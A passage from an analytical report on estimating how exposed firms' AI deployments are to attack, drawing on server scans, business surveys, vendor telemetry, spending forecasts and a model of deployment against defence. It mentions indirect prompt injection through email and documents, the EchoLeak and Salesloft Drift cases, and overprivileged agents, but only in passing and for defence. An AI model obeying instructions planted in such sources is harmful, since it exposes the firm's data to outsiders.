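| Zhou and colleagues | By May 2026 | Live MCP servers, with or without a login | 7,973 |
| Padilla | 15–24 July 2026 | MCP servers seen in at least one of four runs | 640 |
| Pogorelec (Censys) | July 2026 | Addresses with any of 44 AI-related products | 267,915 |
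| Paganini (Mysterium VPN) | By September 2026 | AI endpoints | 36,769 |
| Cornelißen (Rapid7) | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |

### What a scan cannot see

Scans are best at finding software that people host themselves and leave open. Most customers use an assistant that its vendor hosts, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft 365 Copilot. Millions of people may reach such a product through a few addresses, so it can add fewer addresses to a scan's count than a handful of hobby projects.

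Apps on a shared platform cause the same problem. If a platform serves all its apps from a few addresses, a scanner needs each app's hostname to count them. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) reports that researchers found 35,578 apps built with the AI assistant Grok that anyone could open without signing in. Some exposed internal data from X and other organisations.

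A scan also can't detect what is behind a login. Scanning the online shop would find its website, and perhaps the chat window, but wouldn't reveal that the assistant can search every customer's records. It would also miss the connectors, the access tokens and their permissions.

Private connectors don't appear either. Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer and communicate only with the application that started them, and Padilla thinks these may be the majority. Others run inside company networks. An attacker may still reach private connectors through indirect prompt injection.

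EchoLeak began with an email to a hosted assistant, and the attacker in the Salesloft Drift theft used valid tokens stolen from a vendor. Neither attack required the affected companies to have an open AI server, so a scan of their addresses beforehand could have found nothing wrong.

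## What do adoption and usage data reveal about exposure?

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to the latest government survey. Many use hosted assistants such as ChatGPT or Microsoft 365 Copilot, which internet scans mostly miss. Business surveys, annual reports and security companies' records cover these users, but they count different things, and most measure how common AI is rather than what an attacker could reach through it.

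### Business surveys

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in its sample, so each business answers once every twelve weeks. According to *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026), the bureau asked until autumn 2025 whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", which also covers an accountant or a recruiter using a chatbot.

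The share of businesses reporting AI use to the U.S. Census Bureau rose from about 10% under the old question wording in October 2025 to 17.3% under the new wording in November. The old series had risen by only 4 percentage points in a year, so nearly all of that jump came from the wording. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. It had reached 25.0% by the two weeks ending 1 November 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the survey results kept by the consultant Kent Applied. In October the bureau had also replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" because of an executive order, but this had little visible effect on the answers.

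Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025. That figure covers only businesses with at least ten employees (The Brussels Times, *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*), while the US survey includes smaller ones, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. National rates in the EU ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The EU average is probably out of date, since Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) found a rise of 17 points in one year.

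Survey results also depend on who responds. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, so a firm can count as an active user even if its use is fairly light.

The share of firms using AI gives a shop with two employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms had 32% of all employees. The second figure is a better starting point for estimating how many people an attacker could reach through an AI product. Neither figure distinguishes a firm that transcribes phone calls with AI from one whose AI agent can pay invoices, because both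 firms report using AI.

### What companies tell investors

US public companies describe their business and its risks in an annual report called a 10-K, which by law must not be materially misleading. Yu, Fleming and colleagues used these reports to score the large companies in the S&P 500 share index in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (July 2026, revised November 2026). They extracted every paragraph containing a term from a list of AI keywords, then had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each company from 1 to 5.

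| Score | What the filing shows | Example from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No current use, though it may mention AI as a risk or something competitors do | Everest, on the cost of new rules |
| 2 | Exploring AI or preparing for it | Best Buy, on training staff to help customers |
| 3 | AI in specific products or processes, with no emphasis on financial results | Fiserv, on customer service and fraud |
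| 4 | AI in production, with expected savings or revenue | FedEx, on improving efficiency |
| 5 | AI at the core of strategy and financial performance | Meta, on ranking content and advertising |

In 2025, 21% of the companies were using AI at production level or beyond (11% scored 5 and 10% scored 4), up from 5% in 2022. Another 18% scored 1, which Yu and colleagues label "no mention". That group also includes companies that discuss AI only as a threat, so the share whose filings never mention AI is probably smaller.

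Technology companies account for about two thirds of the companies scoring 5. The body of the paper gives the same share for scores of 4 and 5 combined, which can't be right. It reports that 62% of the 76 technology companies scored 4 or 5. That is about 47 companies, less than half of the roughly 105 with those scores in the whole index.

The scores are weak evidence of deployment, even if every statement in the filings is true. Fiserv's statement that it uses AI "in a variety of ways" would be accurate whether ten employees used it or ten thousand. A company may also leave out a chatbot that its whole staff uses, because the chatbot doesn't affect the accounts enough to matter to investors. Whether a company scores 3 or 4 depends partly on whether it talks about money. Among banks, 85% scored 3 and only 8% scored 4, which may be as much because they write their filings cautiously as because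 they are cautious about using AI.

Yu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 across industries between their scores and the Census survey, and 0.87 with a payment company's data on AI purchases. The filings therefore seem to be a sensible way to rank industries. That doesn't validate any one company's score, and it has little bearing on security. Meta received its 5 largely for systems that rank posts and target advertisements, which may have nothing to do with whether an outsider's email can reach an assistant with access to staff mailboxes.

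### Nearly a trillion transactions

Telemetry, data that software collects automatically as people use it, avoids vague answers. Zscaler, which sells a cloud service that inspects its customers' internet traffic, counted 989.3 billion AI transactions from about 9,000 organisations in 2025, or roughly 300,000 per organisation per day. A transaction is in effect one request to a web address that Zscaler classes as AI-related.

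This traffic grew about 83% from 2024 to 2025, though some published accounts give 91%. The first edition of Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026) had 91.2%, which Petri's *Explosive AI Growth Leaves Organizations Grappling With New Attack Surfaces* repeats as 91%. In February 2026, Zscaler (2026) added a correction to its press release, citing a revised calculation. Zscaler's infographic *AI at Internet Scale* gives 83%, and the corrected full report in Japanese, *ThreatLabz 2026 AIセキュリティレポート* (2026), gives 83.3%. The total for 2025 did not change, so the correction implies about 540 billion transactions in 2024 instead of 517 billion.

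The total includes the 39% of requests that Zscaler blocked under its customers' settings, which never reached an AI service. Removing those leaves about 600 billion. Also, a third of the transactions didn't match any known application. Zscaler's software classed them as AI-related from the text and images on the page, and the report gives no error rate for that step.

Grammarly, which checks people's writing, generated 327 billion transactions, about a third of the total, and customers blocked more than half of them. ChatGPT generated 120 billion. Grammarly probably leads because it works in the background while people write, whereas someone has to decide to ask ChatGPT a question.

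An application that gets more requests doesn't necessarily get more sensitive ones. Zscaler also counts the times its software stopped someone from sending an AI application protected data, such as a Social Security number or source code. It counted 410 million for ChatGPT and 242 million for the coding assistant Codeium. Grammarly isn't in the top ten, and the tenth application had under a million. That may be partly because many customers block Grammarly altogether. The counts also depend on the rules each customer has set.

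Zscaler counted more than 3,400 AI applications, about four times as many as the year before. Zscaler says its analysis "now includes" that many, so some of the increase may come from a longer list of recognised products. Many of the applications have little traffic, and no firm uses close to that many. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that organisations used an average of 10 AI applications a month.

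### Users, applications and transactions

The usual counts of users, applications and transactions can move independently because each measures a different part of exposure. The number of users indicates how many people's accounts and data an attacker might reach. The number of applications indicates how many vendors hold the firm's data or tokens and how many products somebody has to secure. The number of transactions indicates how often data passes between the firm and those vendors.

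| What changes | Users | Applications | Transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writing checker sends text after every word instead of every sentence | 1,000 | Unchanged | Many times higher |
| Staff replace ten small tools with one that does the same work | 1,000 | Ten become one | Roughly unchanged |
| Another 1,000 employees get the same assistant | 2,000 | Unchanged | Roughly doubled |

The first change hardly affects security, since the vendor receives the same text in smaller pieces, but it could increase transactions by more than the 83% that Zscaler reports for a whole year. The second reduces the number of vendors that could lose the firm's data, but the remaining vendor now holds all of it. The third doubles the number of people an attacker can target. Anyone who saw only one of the three columns would misjudge at least one of these changes.

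### What inventories find on a firm's own machines

A firm can also search its own computers for AI software. Tenable sells scanners that do this, and its *How much cyber risk does AI create for organizations?* reports 457 million AI-related security issues at more than 7,000 customers over 30 days in 2026, an average of about 62,000 per customer. The scanners used 274 AI-specific checks. The issues include incorrect settings, exposed passwords or keys, and components that nobody manages.

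The number of issues doesn't measure how many AI applications a firm has or how many break-ins it has suffered, and few firms are close to the average of 62,000. *Do You Think You Have No AI Exposures?*, an older Tenable analysis, reported up to 100 detections of AI applications a day at small organisations and more than 30,000 at very large ones. At those rates, one very large organisation would add as much to a monthly total as 300 small ones. If the newer data are similarly uneven, most customers have far fewer than 62,000 issues. A median would have been more informative.

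Scanners may also count the same thing repeatedly. The older analysis found 1.7 million instances of AI applications on 287,000 machines, but its table of browser extensions gives a raw count of 6.8 million for Grammarly alone. Tenable does not explain the difference, which could come from repeated scans of the same extension. It also doesn't specify whether the 457 million issues include repeat counts.

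An inventory is better than network traffic data at finding software that rarely contacts a known AI website, but it covers only the machines that the firm scans. It can also miss AI features in ordinary business software that run on the vendor's servers, such as automatic summaries in a customer database. Zscaler calls this embedded AI one of the least visible sources of risk. These features often inherit the employee's existing permissions.

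### Shadow AI

Shadow AI means AI tools that staff use without their IT department's approval or knowledge. A widely quoted figure comes from Reco, which sells AI security software. In *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*, Muncaster (2026) reports that 80% of the AI tools Reco found operate without oversight. The data are anonymised records from large enterprises that use Reco's platform. Reco's chief executive describes the other 20% as "governed by IT oversight", but Muncaster doesn't say whether that means formal approval, active monitoring or an entry on a list.

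The 80% figure counts tools, regardless of how much each is used. Suppose a firm's staff use ten AI tools, and its IT department has approved only the two most popular, which handle 95% of the work. Then 80% of the tools lack oversight, but they handle only 5% of the work. This would also fit Zscaler's finding that approved tools account for most AI activity in its customers' traffic. But a rarely used tool can still be dangerous if someone has given it access to the firm's whole file store.

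Reco also estimates that small and medium-sized businesses have 414 unsanctioned tools per 1,000 employees. A firm with ten employees and four unsanctioned tools has a rate of 400 per 1,000, but a firm with 1,000 employees wouldn't necessarily have 414 different tools, because its employees would often share the same ones.

Public surveys provide some evidence of shadow AI that doesn't come from vendors. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals in one survey said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. In separate Census data, firms that reported using AI employed only 32% of workers. Even if all of those workers used it, about 9% of workers would be using AI at firms that hadn't reported any.

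The two surveys may define use differently, and some of the 41% may work for government or other employers that the Census survey leaves out. The person answering for a firm may also not know whether it uses AI. In the health care sector, for example, 27.6% of businesses answered yes in early October 2026, 63.0% answered no, and about 9% gave neither answer. The gap between the surveys still suggests that managers underestimate how much AI their staff use, although it doesn't support a figure as precise as four in five.

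### How typical are a security vendor's customers?

The average customer of Zscaler or Reco probably uses more AI than the average firm, because firms that buy security software tend to be larger and large firms use more AI. In the Census survey, the AI use rate was 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and between 21% and 24% for those with fewer than 50. Finance and insurance companies produced 23% of Zscaler's AI traffic, far more than they would in a random sample of businesses.

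The bias can be even stronger when customers choose whether to check for AI. In Tenable's older analysis, a third of the customers that ran its AI checks found AI applications. Firms that suspect their staff of using AI have more reason to run the checks, so the share among all customers could be lower. It could also be higher if the firms that didn't run them had the least control over staff use of AI. Zscaler's claim that 100% of the AI systems it tested had critical vulnerabilities comes from attack tests in just over 25 company environments, not from its 9,000 customers.

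A vendor's total traffic also rises when it signs new customers, so its growth rate can overstate growth per customer. If Zscaler had gained 10% more customers of average size in 2025, its 83% growth in total traffic would amount to 67% per customer (1.833/1.10 ≈ 1.67). Zscaler doesn't publish growth for a fixed group of customers. Its country figures cover only June to December and show growth above 83% in 19 of the 20 busiest countries, so the growth rate probably also depends on which months are counted.

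Vendor data are good evidence that a practice occurs, such as staff pasting Social Security numbers into ChatGPT. They can also support comparisons between products, such as ChatGPT and Codeium, within one group of customers. For others to estimate a rate for firms in general, vendors would need to publish results by industry and firm size, which could then be weighted to match the mix of firms in the economy.

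### Two firms with 200 users each

None of these sources records which systems a firm has connected to its AI products or what permissions it has granted. Reco came closest by examining 500 public MCP servers, half of which could run shell commands, but it did not record which of those servers its customers had connected.

The number of installed agents is a poor measure of exposure, as one of Tenable's own examples shows. A customer's scan found 12 unapproved copies of the OpenClaw agent. Further investigation showed that a contractor hired to test software had installed them on the customer's cloud machines and controlled them through the messaging app Telegram. The contractor also had API keys and access to much of the customer's source code. Tenable's statistics would have counted 12 copies on isolated test machines the same way.

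Staff at two hypothetical accountancy firms use the same assistant equally often. At the first firm, the assistant reads only what staff type into it and has no tools. The second firm has connected it to incoming email, a portal where clients upload documents, and the web. The second firm's assistant can also send email, fetch web addresses and pay invoices, and its access token opens every client's file.

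| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to the Census question | Yes | Yes |
| Users | 200 | 200 |
| AI applications | 1 | 1 |
| Requests from staff per day | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Sources that outsiders can write to | 0 | 3 |
| Actions outside the chat | 0 | 3 |
| Source-to-action pairs | 0 | 9 |
| Client files within reach | Only text that staff paste in | 50,000 |

Surveys and vendors publish data like that in the first four rows. The second firm's extra activity may not appear in its network traffic, because a hosted assistant can contact a cloud database directly from the vendor's servers. The last four rows would have to come from the firm's own records, such as its list of approved applications and their permissions, or a document like AgentRiskBOM. If the second firm restricted the assistant to the file of the client an employee was working on, the number of files within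 reach would fall from 50,000 to one, but its user, application and request counts would stay the same.

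## Can spending on AI be used to estimate exposure?

Both accountancy firms could also pay the same amount for their assistant, although one has no source-to-action pairs and the other has nine. Analysts still use spending as a stand-in for exposure because money is easy to count. Listed AI companies report revenue every quarter, and research firms publish forecasts by category. Ramp, which issues company payment cards, uses its customers' purchases to track which businesses pay for AI. Payment data of this kind also ranked industries in much the same order as Yu and colleagues' scores from annual reports. Records of connectors and permissions, by contrast, usually stay inside each customer's company.

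### What the spending figures include

In November 2026 the research firm Gartner forecast that worldwide AI spending would reach $4 trillion in 2027, up 47.5% from 2026. The figures by category appear in IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Category | 2026 ($ billion) | 2027 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 1,563 | 2,397 |
| AI services | 576 | 746 |
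| AI software | 458 | 649 |
| AI cybersecurity | 51 | 86 |
| AI agents and assistants | 30 | 67 |
| Generative AI models | 28 | 51 |
| Development platforms and data | 39 | 53 |
| Total | 2,746 | 4,050 |

Infrastructure (servers, chips, networks, rented computing and devices) makes up 57% of the 2026 total. In an earlier forecast from May, Gartner (2026) said that technology companies and the largest cloud providers had driven most AI spending so far, and that other enterprises had "yet to really flex their spending potential".

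Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates only what enterprises pay to use generative AI, which it puts at $176.8 billion a year as of September 2026, up from $33 billion in 2025. Applications account for $77.3 billion, including $34 billion for coding tools and $25 billion for chatbots. Menlo is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits if the market looks large. Campus Technology's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth* (2026) notes that the $176.8 billion is an annualised rate, not money that firms had spent by September. The estimate is also partly modelled. According to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026), it covers the whole world, but the survey behind the report questioned nearly 400 decision-makers in the United States.

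Company accounts are firmer evidence because they record actual sales. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Over roughly the same year, the share of US businesses that reported using AI to the Census Bureau rose by less than half. Most of Anthropic's growth must therefore have come from something other than new firms adopting AI, such as heavier use by existing customers or a larger share of the market.

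Estimates of AI spending differ mainly because they count different things. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (2026) compares four published figures for 2025, which vary 40-fold, from Menlo's $37 billion to Gartner's $1.478 trillion. Gartner counts the full price of any device with an AI feature, so a $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter adds $1,200 to its total. The market research firm IDC leaves the phone out and estimates $307 billion. Menlo asked US firms which budget items they considered generative AI.

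The figures also change after publication. In September 2025, Gartner (2025) estimated that year's spending at nearly $1.5 trillion, but its May 2026 table gives $1.76 trillion for the same year. Menlo Ventures (2025) reported $37 billion for 2025, but its 2026 edition gives $33 billion, possibly because Menlo now counts only spending on deploying AI.

### From dollars to integrations

To turn spending into an estimate of exposure, an analyst has to work out how many deployments the money pays for, how many integrations they have, and how many of those outsiders can reach:

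exposed integrations = spending × share going to applications ÷ yearly cost per deployment × integrations per deployment × share that outsiders can reach

Here a deployment is one firm's use of one AI product. Outsiders can reach an integration if they can send text through it to the model, as with a support mailbox. The first two values come from Menlo's estimates, and the other three are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works.

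| Quantity | Value | Source | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise spending on using AI | $176.8 billion a year | Menlo Ventures | $176.8 billion |
| Share going to applications | 43.7% | Menlo Ventures | $77.3 billion |
| Yearly cost per deployment | $50,000 | Assumption | 1.5 million deployments |
| Integrations per deployment | 5 | Assumption | 7.7 million integrations |
| Share that outsiders can reach | 30% | Assumption | 2.3 million exposed integrations |

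The spending data add no information about security to this result. An analyst who assumed ten integrations per deployment instead of five would get 4.6 million from the same spending figures.

The measured share of live MCP servers without a login, 41%, would be a poor replacement for the 30%. Most integrations would never appear in an internet scan, and a mailbox connector that requires a token can still pass strangers' emails to the model.

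### How large the error becomes

Suppose application spending, cost per deployment, integrations per deployment and the reachable share could each be off by a factor of 2 in either direction. If all four errors push the result the same way, the result is off by a factor of 2⁴ = 16. The true number could be anywhere from about 145,000 to 37 million.

When an analyst multiplies uncertain values, independent errors partly cancel because they are rarely all in the same direction. The logarithms of the errors add, and their combined size grows with the square root of the number of errors. Four inputs that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 therefore give a typical error of 2^√4 = 4, which puts the estimate between about 580,000 and 9.3 million. If a factor of 2 covers two thirds of the plausible values for each input, a factor of 4 covers roughly two thirds of those for the product.

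The errors may not be independent. A large deployment tends to cost more and to have more integrations, so if an analyst underestimates both, the two errors partly cancel. A survey could ask firms for their integrations per dollar of AI spending, which would replace two uncertain inputs with one. If that input were also uncertain by a factor of 2, the typical error would fall from a factor of 4 to about 3.3 (2^√3), a fairly small improvement for the effort.

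A factor of 2 also understates the uncertainty in application spending. Menlo's $77.3 billion falls between Gartner's 2026 figures for two categories, $30 billion for agents and assistants and $458 billion for AI software. With the other assumptions unchanged, Gartner's two figures give estimates of 900,000 and 13.7 million exposed integrations, a 15-fold range.

Growth in spending matches growth in exposure only if the cost per deployment stays the same, so that errors in the assumptions are equal every year and cancel. Menlo's survey suggests the cost changed. According to Campus Technology, respondents' average spending rose to 4.7 times the previous year's level and the median to 2.2 times, because a few heavy spenders pulled the average up.

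Total spending is the number of customers multiplied by the average bill, so dividing the 5.4-fold growth in total spending by the 4.7-fold growth in the average bill implies about 15% more paying firms. This is close to Menlo's direct finding that the share of enterprises paying for AI rose from 55% to 65%, an 18% increase. The median bill describes a typical firm better, but dividing by its growth would wrongly suggest that the number of paying firms had grown about two and a half times.

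### Chips, prices and free software

Spending on data centres can rise a great deal without anyone connecting an AI assistant to another system. Between May and November, Gartner raised its forecast for 2026 AI spending by $150 billion, of which $132 billion was for infrastructure. An estimate that treated applications as a fixed share of the total would have put exposure 6% higher, mostly because of spending on servers. Gartner also attributes some of the growth in server spending to "memflation", the rising price of the machines, rather than to additional hardware.

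There is also a delay between spending and use. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* estimates that a data centre starts to earn revenue 18 to 24 months after the money is spent on it. Infrastructure spending in 2026 may therefore help estimate how much AI customers will be able to use in 2028, but it is little help in estimating what they have connected now.

Using vendors' revenue instead can count the same dollar more than once, because several companies can report it. The cloud company CoreWeave received 67% of its revenue from Microsoft, which resold the computing power to its own customers. Both companies record a sale, but only Microsoft's customer uses the AI.

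Changes in price can make spending and use move in opposite directions. From February 2023 to October 2025, the price of sending text to the leading models fell by about 96%, according to the same study. A $10,000 bill would fall to $400 for the same work. An analyst who tracked the bill would think the customer had almost stopped using AI, even though every connector was still in place. The trend then partly reversed, and in April 2026 GPT-5.4 cost twice as much per unit of input text as GPT-5 had.

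Spending can also rise because an existing agent does more work. On OpenRouter, where developers buy access to many models, agents now generate 80% of all tokens, the small pieces of text that vendors use to measure and charge for use. Menlo Ventures, which has also invested in OpenRouter, reports that use by agents grew 37-fold from February 2026, while use by people grew fivefold. If the online shop's assistant checks every parcel hourly instead of daily, its model bill could rise many times over. The number of source-to-action pairs would stay the same, but a planted instruction would have more chances to take effect.

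Free software adds exposure but almost no spending. Openly published models handled 19% of US enterprises' tokens in September 2026 but accounted for 4% of what those firms spent on models. The gap is due to price, which 岳 reports averaged $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of the tokens would account for 0.19 × 0.13 / (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) = 4.2% of the spending. A dollar spent on open models therefore buys more than five times as many tokens as a dollar spent on closed ones.

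Even that comparison covers only usage billed by the token. A firm that runs a model on its own computer with Ollama pays for hardware and electricity, and neither purchase is likely to be labelled as AI. Most MCP servers and agent skills are free. OpenClaw has tens of thousands of exposed control panels, but it would show up in spending data only through the paid models that some owners connect to it.

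### One payment, one connector or a hundred

If connectors come with the subscription, a firm pays the same for a hundred as for one. Suppose two customers each pay $50,000 a year for the same assistant. The first connects only an internal handbook, while the second connects a hundred systems, 30 of which carry text from outsiders. The chain gives each customer 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 exposed integrations, but the first has none and the second has 30.

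Such differences average out over many customers only if the assumed averages are right, and spending data can't supply those averages. Averaging doesn't help an insurer or buyer who has to judge one firm.

AI features inside ordinary business software are harder still to find in the accounts. A vendor that adds an assistant to its customer database may raise the price of the whole product or not charge for the assistant at all. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* found that only four of 68 AI vendors had AI revenue figures in their regulatory filings, the most reliable class of source. US accounting rules don't require companies to report AI as a separate segment. A low AI revenue figure from a software company may mean that few customers use its AI features, or only that the company sells them as part of other products.

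Payment records are more useful inside a single firm. The IT department can use expense claims for AI subscriptions to discover tools and then check what they have access to. The amount spent hardly matters for this purpose, because a tool with a $20 subscription can hold an access token for the whole file store.

### What companies spend on securing AI

Exposure depends on protection as well as attack surface, so some analysts compare spending on AI with spending on securing it. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that the market for securing AI would reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027, a rise of 68.7%. That implies about $2.8 billion in 2026. The market includes tools that protect AI applications, control how staff use them, manage compliance, and filter traffic between applications and models.

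| Compared with 2026 spending on | Amount ($ billion) | Spent on securing AI per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and assistants (IT之家) | 30 | $9.50 |
| Enterprise AI applications (Menlo Ventures) | 77.3 | $3.70 |
| All AI (IT之家) | 2,746 | $0.10 |

Whether security spending is catching up depends on what it is compared with. Spending on securing AI should grow faster in 2027 than AI spending as a whole (68.7% against 47.5%). But Gartner expects spending on agents and assistants to more than double, so the $9.50 would fall to about $7.20. The comparison with agents is more relevant to attack surface because agents, unlike server racks, act on other systems.

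The $4.8 billion figure may itself be wrong. Gartner divides the market into four main areas and says the largest will be worth almost $851 million in 2027, so the four together can't exceed $3.4 billion. Either the market includes other areas or one of the figures is wrong. Gartner's separate category of "AI cybersecurity", worth $86 billion in 2027, is 18 times the $4.8 billion and presumably consists mostly of security products that use AI, whatever they protect. Putting that figure in the table would make AI look far better defended.

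Ordinary security spending also protects AI products. A system that limits what each account may do also limits an assistant that uses the account, and a firm may have bought that system years before it had any AI. In a survey of about 300 security leaders, the consultancy BCG found that overall security spending grew by 12% in 2025, rather than the expected 7%, and it attributes much of the continuing budget growth to AI. Yet only 23% of the respondents monitored or logged their agents, and fewer than 20% had tools to detect prompt injection. Most firms had evidently not yet used their larger budgets to buy controls specific to AI. Some of the best protection also costs little. For example, a firm that disconnects an unused mailbox reduces its exposure without adding anything to Gartner's total.

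### A model of deployment and defence

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, sets out a mathematical model of how deployment and defence jointly determine a firm's losses. If a is how widely the firm deploys AI and d is how much it invests in defending it, the probability of a breach is

p = a / (a + d)

The loss from a breach is also proportional to a, because an attacker who gets in can spread further when the AI is part of more systems. Multiplying the probability of a breach by this loss gives an expected loss proportional to a² / (a + d).

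Suppose d is 8 and the firm doubles a from 2 to 4. The probability of a breach rises from 2/10 = 0.20 to 4/12 = 0.33. The expected loss rises 3.3-fold, from 4/10 to 16/12, because a breach is 1.67 times as likely and costs twice as much. If the firm had also doubled its defence, the probability would have stayed at 0.20 and the expected loss would only have doubled.

How much defence is worth buying depends on two other quantities: the capability of the AI, θ (theta), and the severity of breaches in the firm's line of business, λ (lambda). Expected loss in full is λθa² / (a + d). When λθ is greater than 1, the firm keeps its combined cost of losses and defence as low as possible by choosing

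d = a(√(λθ) − 1)

With λθ = 25, for example, the best defence is four times the level of deployment.

| Deployment a | Defence d | Breach probability | Expected loss | Loss plus defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 10 | 18 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.33 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.20 | 20 | 36 |

A firm that follows this rule has a breach probability of 1/√(λθ), which doesn't depend on a. If it deploys ten times as much AI, it spends ten times as much on defence and suffers breaches no more often, but each breach costs more. A steady breach rate would therefore not prove that deployment is harmless. AI spending alone is also not enough to predict breaches, since in this model their probability depends on the ratio of deployment to defence.

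Dollar figures can't be put directly into the formula, because Choi's a and d are index numbers for the intensity of exposure and defence, and nothing in the model establishes that a dollar of software creates as much exposure as a dollar of security removes. Using $77.3 billion for applications and $2.8 billion for securing AI would give a breach probability of 77.3 / 80.1 = 0.97, which is meaningless. Choi also allows p to be read as the share of AI-related exposure that the firm leaves undefended. Where λθ is below 1, defence isn't worth its cost and p equals 1, which means only that the firm has added no defence specific to AI.

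The formula for p is an assumption borrowed from economic models of contests, and Choi did not fit it to any record of breaches. Choi also considers a modest change to the formula, raising a to a power greater than 1 to reflect that an attacker needs only one way in while the defender has to guard them all. With a power of 2 and d at 8, doubling a from 2 to 4 raises the probability from 0.33 to 0.67. The result about optimal defence also no longer holds, and every doubling of deployment makes a breach about 1.4 times as likely even when the firm adjusts its defence.

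### When better AI leads to less deployment

Choi's main result, the deployment paradox, is that a firm may sensibly deploy less AI when the AI improves. Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems more access to data and more authority to act, without better controls. An improvement then raises both the value of each deployment and the damage a breach can do, and where breaches are expensive, the damage can grow faster.

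Choi illustrates this by setting λ from IBM's 2024 figures for the average cost of a data breach. The overall average of $4.88 million corresponds to a λ of 1, so λ is 0.71 for retail ($3.48 million) and 2.00 for health care ($9.77 million). The table shows the most profitable level of deployment as capability rises.

| Capability θ | Retail | Health care |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.15 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.29 | 1.17 |
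| 2 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.23 | 1.68 |

The retailer deploys more with every improvement. The hospital cuts back until θ reaches 2, the value of its λ, and then expands because the productivity gain exceeds the extra cost of security. No such dip occurs for any firm whose λ is 1 or less. Choi cautions that these thresholds depend on how the model scales productivity and losses, so the table doesn't establish that real hospitals are near the turning point.

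Deployment itself is a poor guide to expected loss in this example. As θ rises from 0.5 to 2, the hospital reduces its deployment by a third, from 1.50 to 1.00, and begins to invest in defence. Its expected loss still grows by a third, from 1.5 to 2.0, because each remaining system has more authority. The hospital's AI spending could rise or fall. If the better model costs twice as much, the hospital will spend more on AI while connecting it to less.

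The paradox depends on the link between capability and access. If the hospital gave a better model the same access as the old one, improvements in the model would always lead to more deployment. Choi cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations said they give AI agents more privileges than necessary. This suggests that excess access is common, but it doesn't show that access grows with capability. Choi acknowledges that no existing dataset records how much authority firms give AI systems of different capability. Choi also models attackers as passive and describes all of a firm's AI with one number, a, so a chatbot without tools and an agent that can pay invoices differ only in how much they add to it.

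## Do more deployments and integrations bring more attacks?

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,001 incidents in which an AI system contributed to harm, recorded in three public databases between January 2016 and September 2026. The incidents range from abusive chatbot replies to security failures, so only some are attacks on AI products. Deployment grew over the same period, but that does not show that one caused the other. A count of incidents can rise because people report more of them, because more people use the systems, or because each use has become more dangerous.

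### One rising count, several explanations

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 firms have an AI assistant connected to their email in one year and 50,000 in the next. A news database lists 20 thefts of data through these assistants in the first year and 60 in the second. The number of thefts has tripled, but the number per 1,000 firms has fallen from 2 to 1.2. Harm per exposure, the number of harmful events divided by a measure of use, has therefore fallen by 40%.

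This assumes that the same share of thefts reaches the database each year. If the share fell from 30% to 10%, the true numbers of thefts would be about 67 and 600, and harm per exposure would have risen by 80%. If the share rose from 10% to 20%, the true numbers would be 200 and 300, and harm per exposure would have fallen by 70%.

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that for most kinds of AI nobody knows the number to divide by. It also isn't always clear what to count. For medical AI, Santoro suggests counting every output of the model, every decision in which a clinician responds to the AI, or every patient visit that involves AI. For an email assistant, the unit could be firms, tasks or connectors. If the average firm in the example had also doubled its connectors, the number of connectors would have grown tenfold, and thefts per connector would have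 fallen by 70%.

Even an accurate average can hide the effect of integrations. Suppose that 10,000 of the 50,000 firms in the second year have more than ten connectors and suffer 40 of the 60 thefts. Their rate is 4 per 1,000, compared with 0.5 per 1,000 for the rest. The average risk has fallen since the previous year, yet heavily connected firms are eight times as likely to lose data. Some of that difference might come from their size, since large firms tend to have more connectors and more data worth stealing.

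### A framework that separates harm from use

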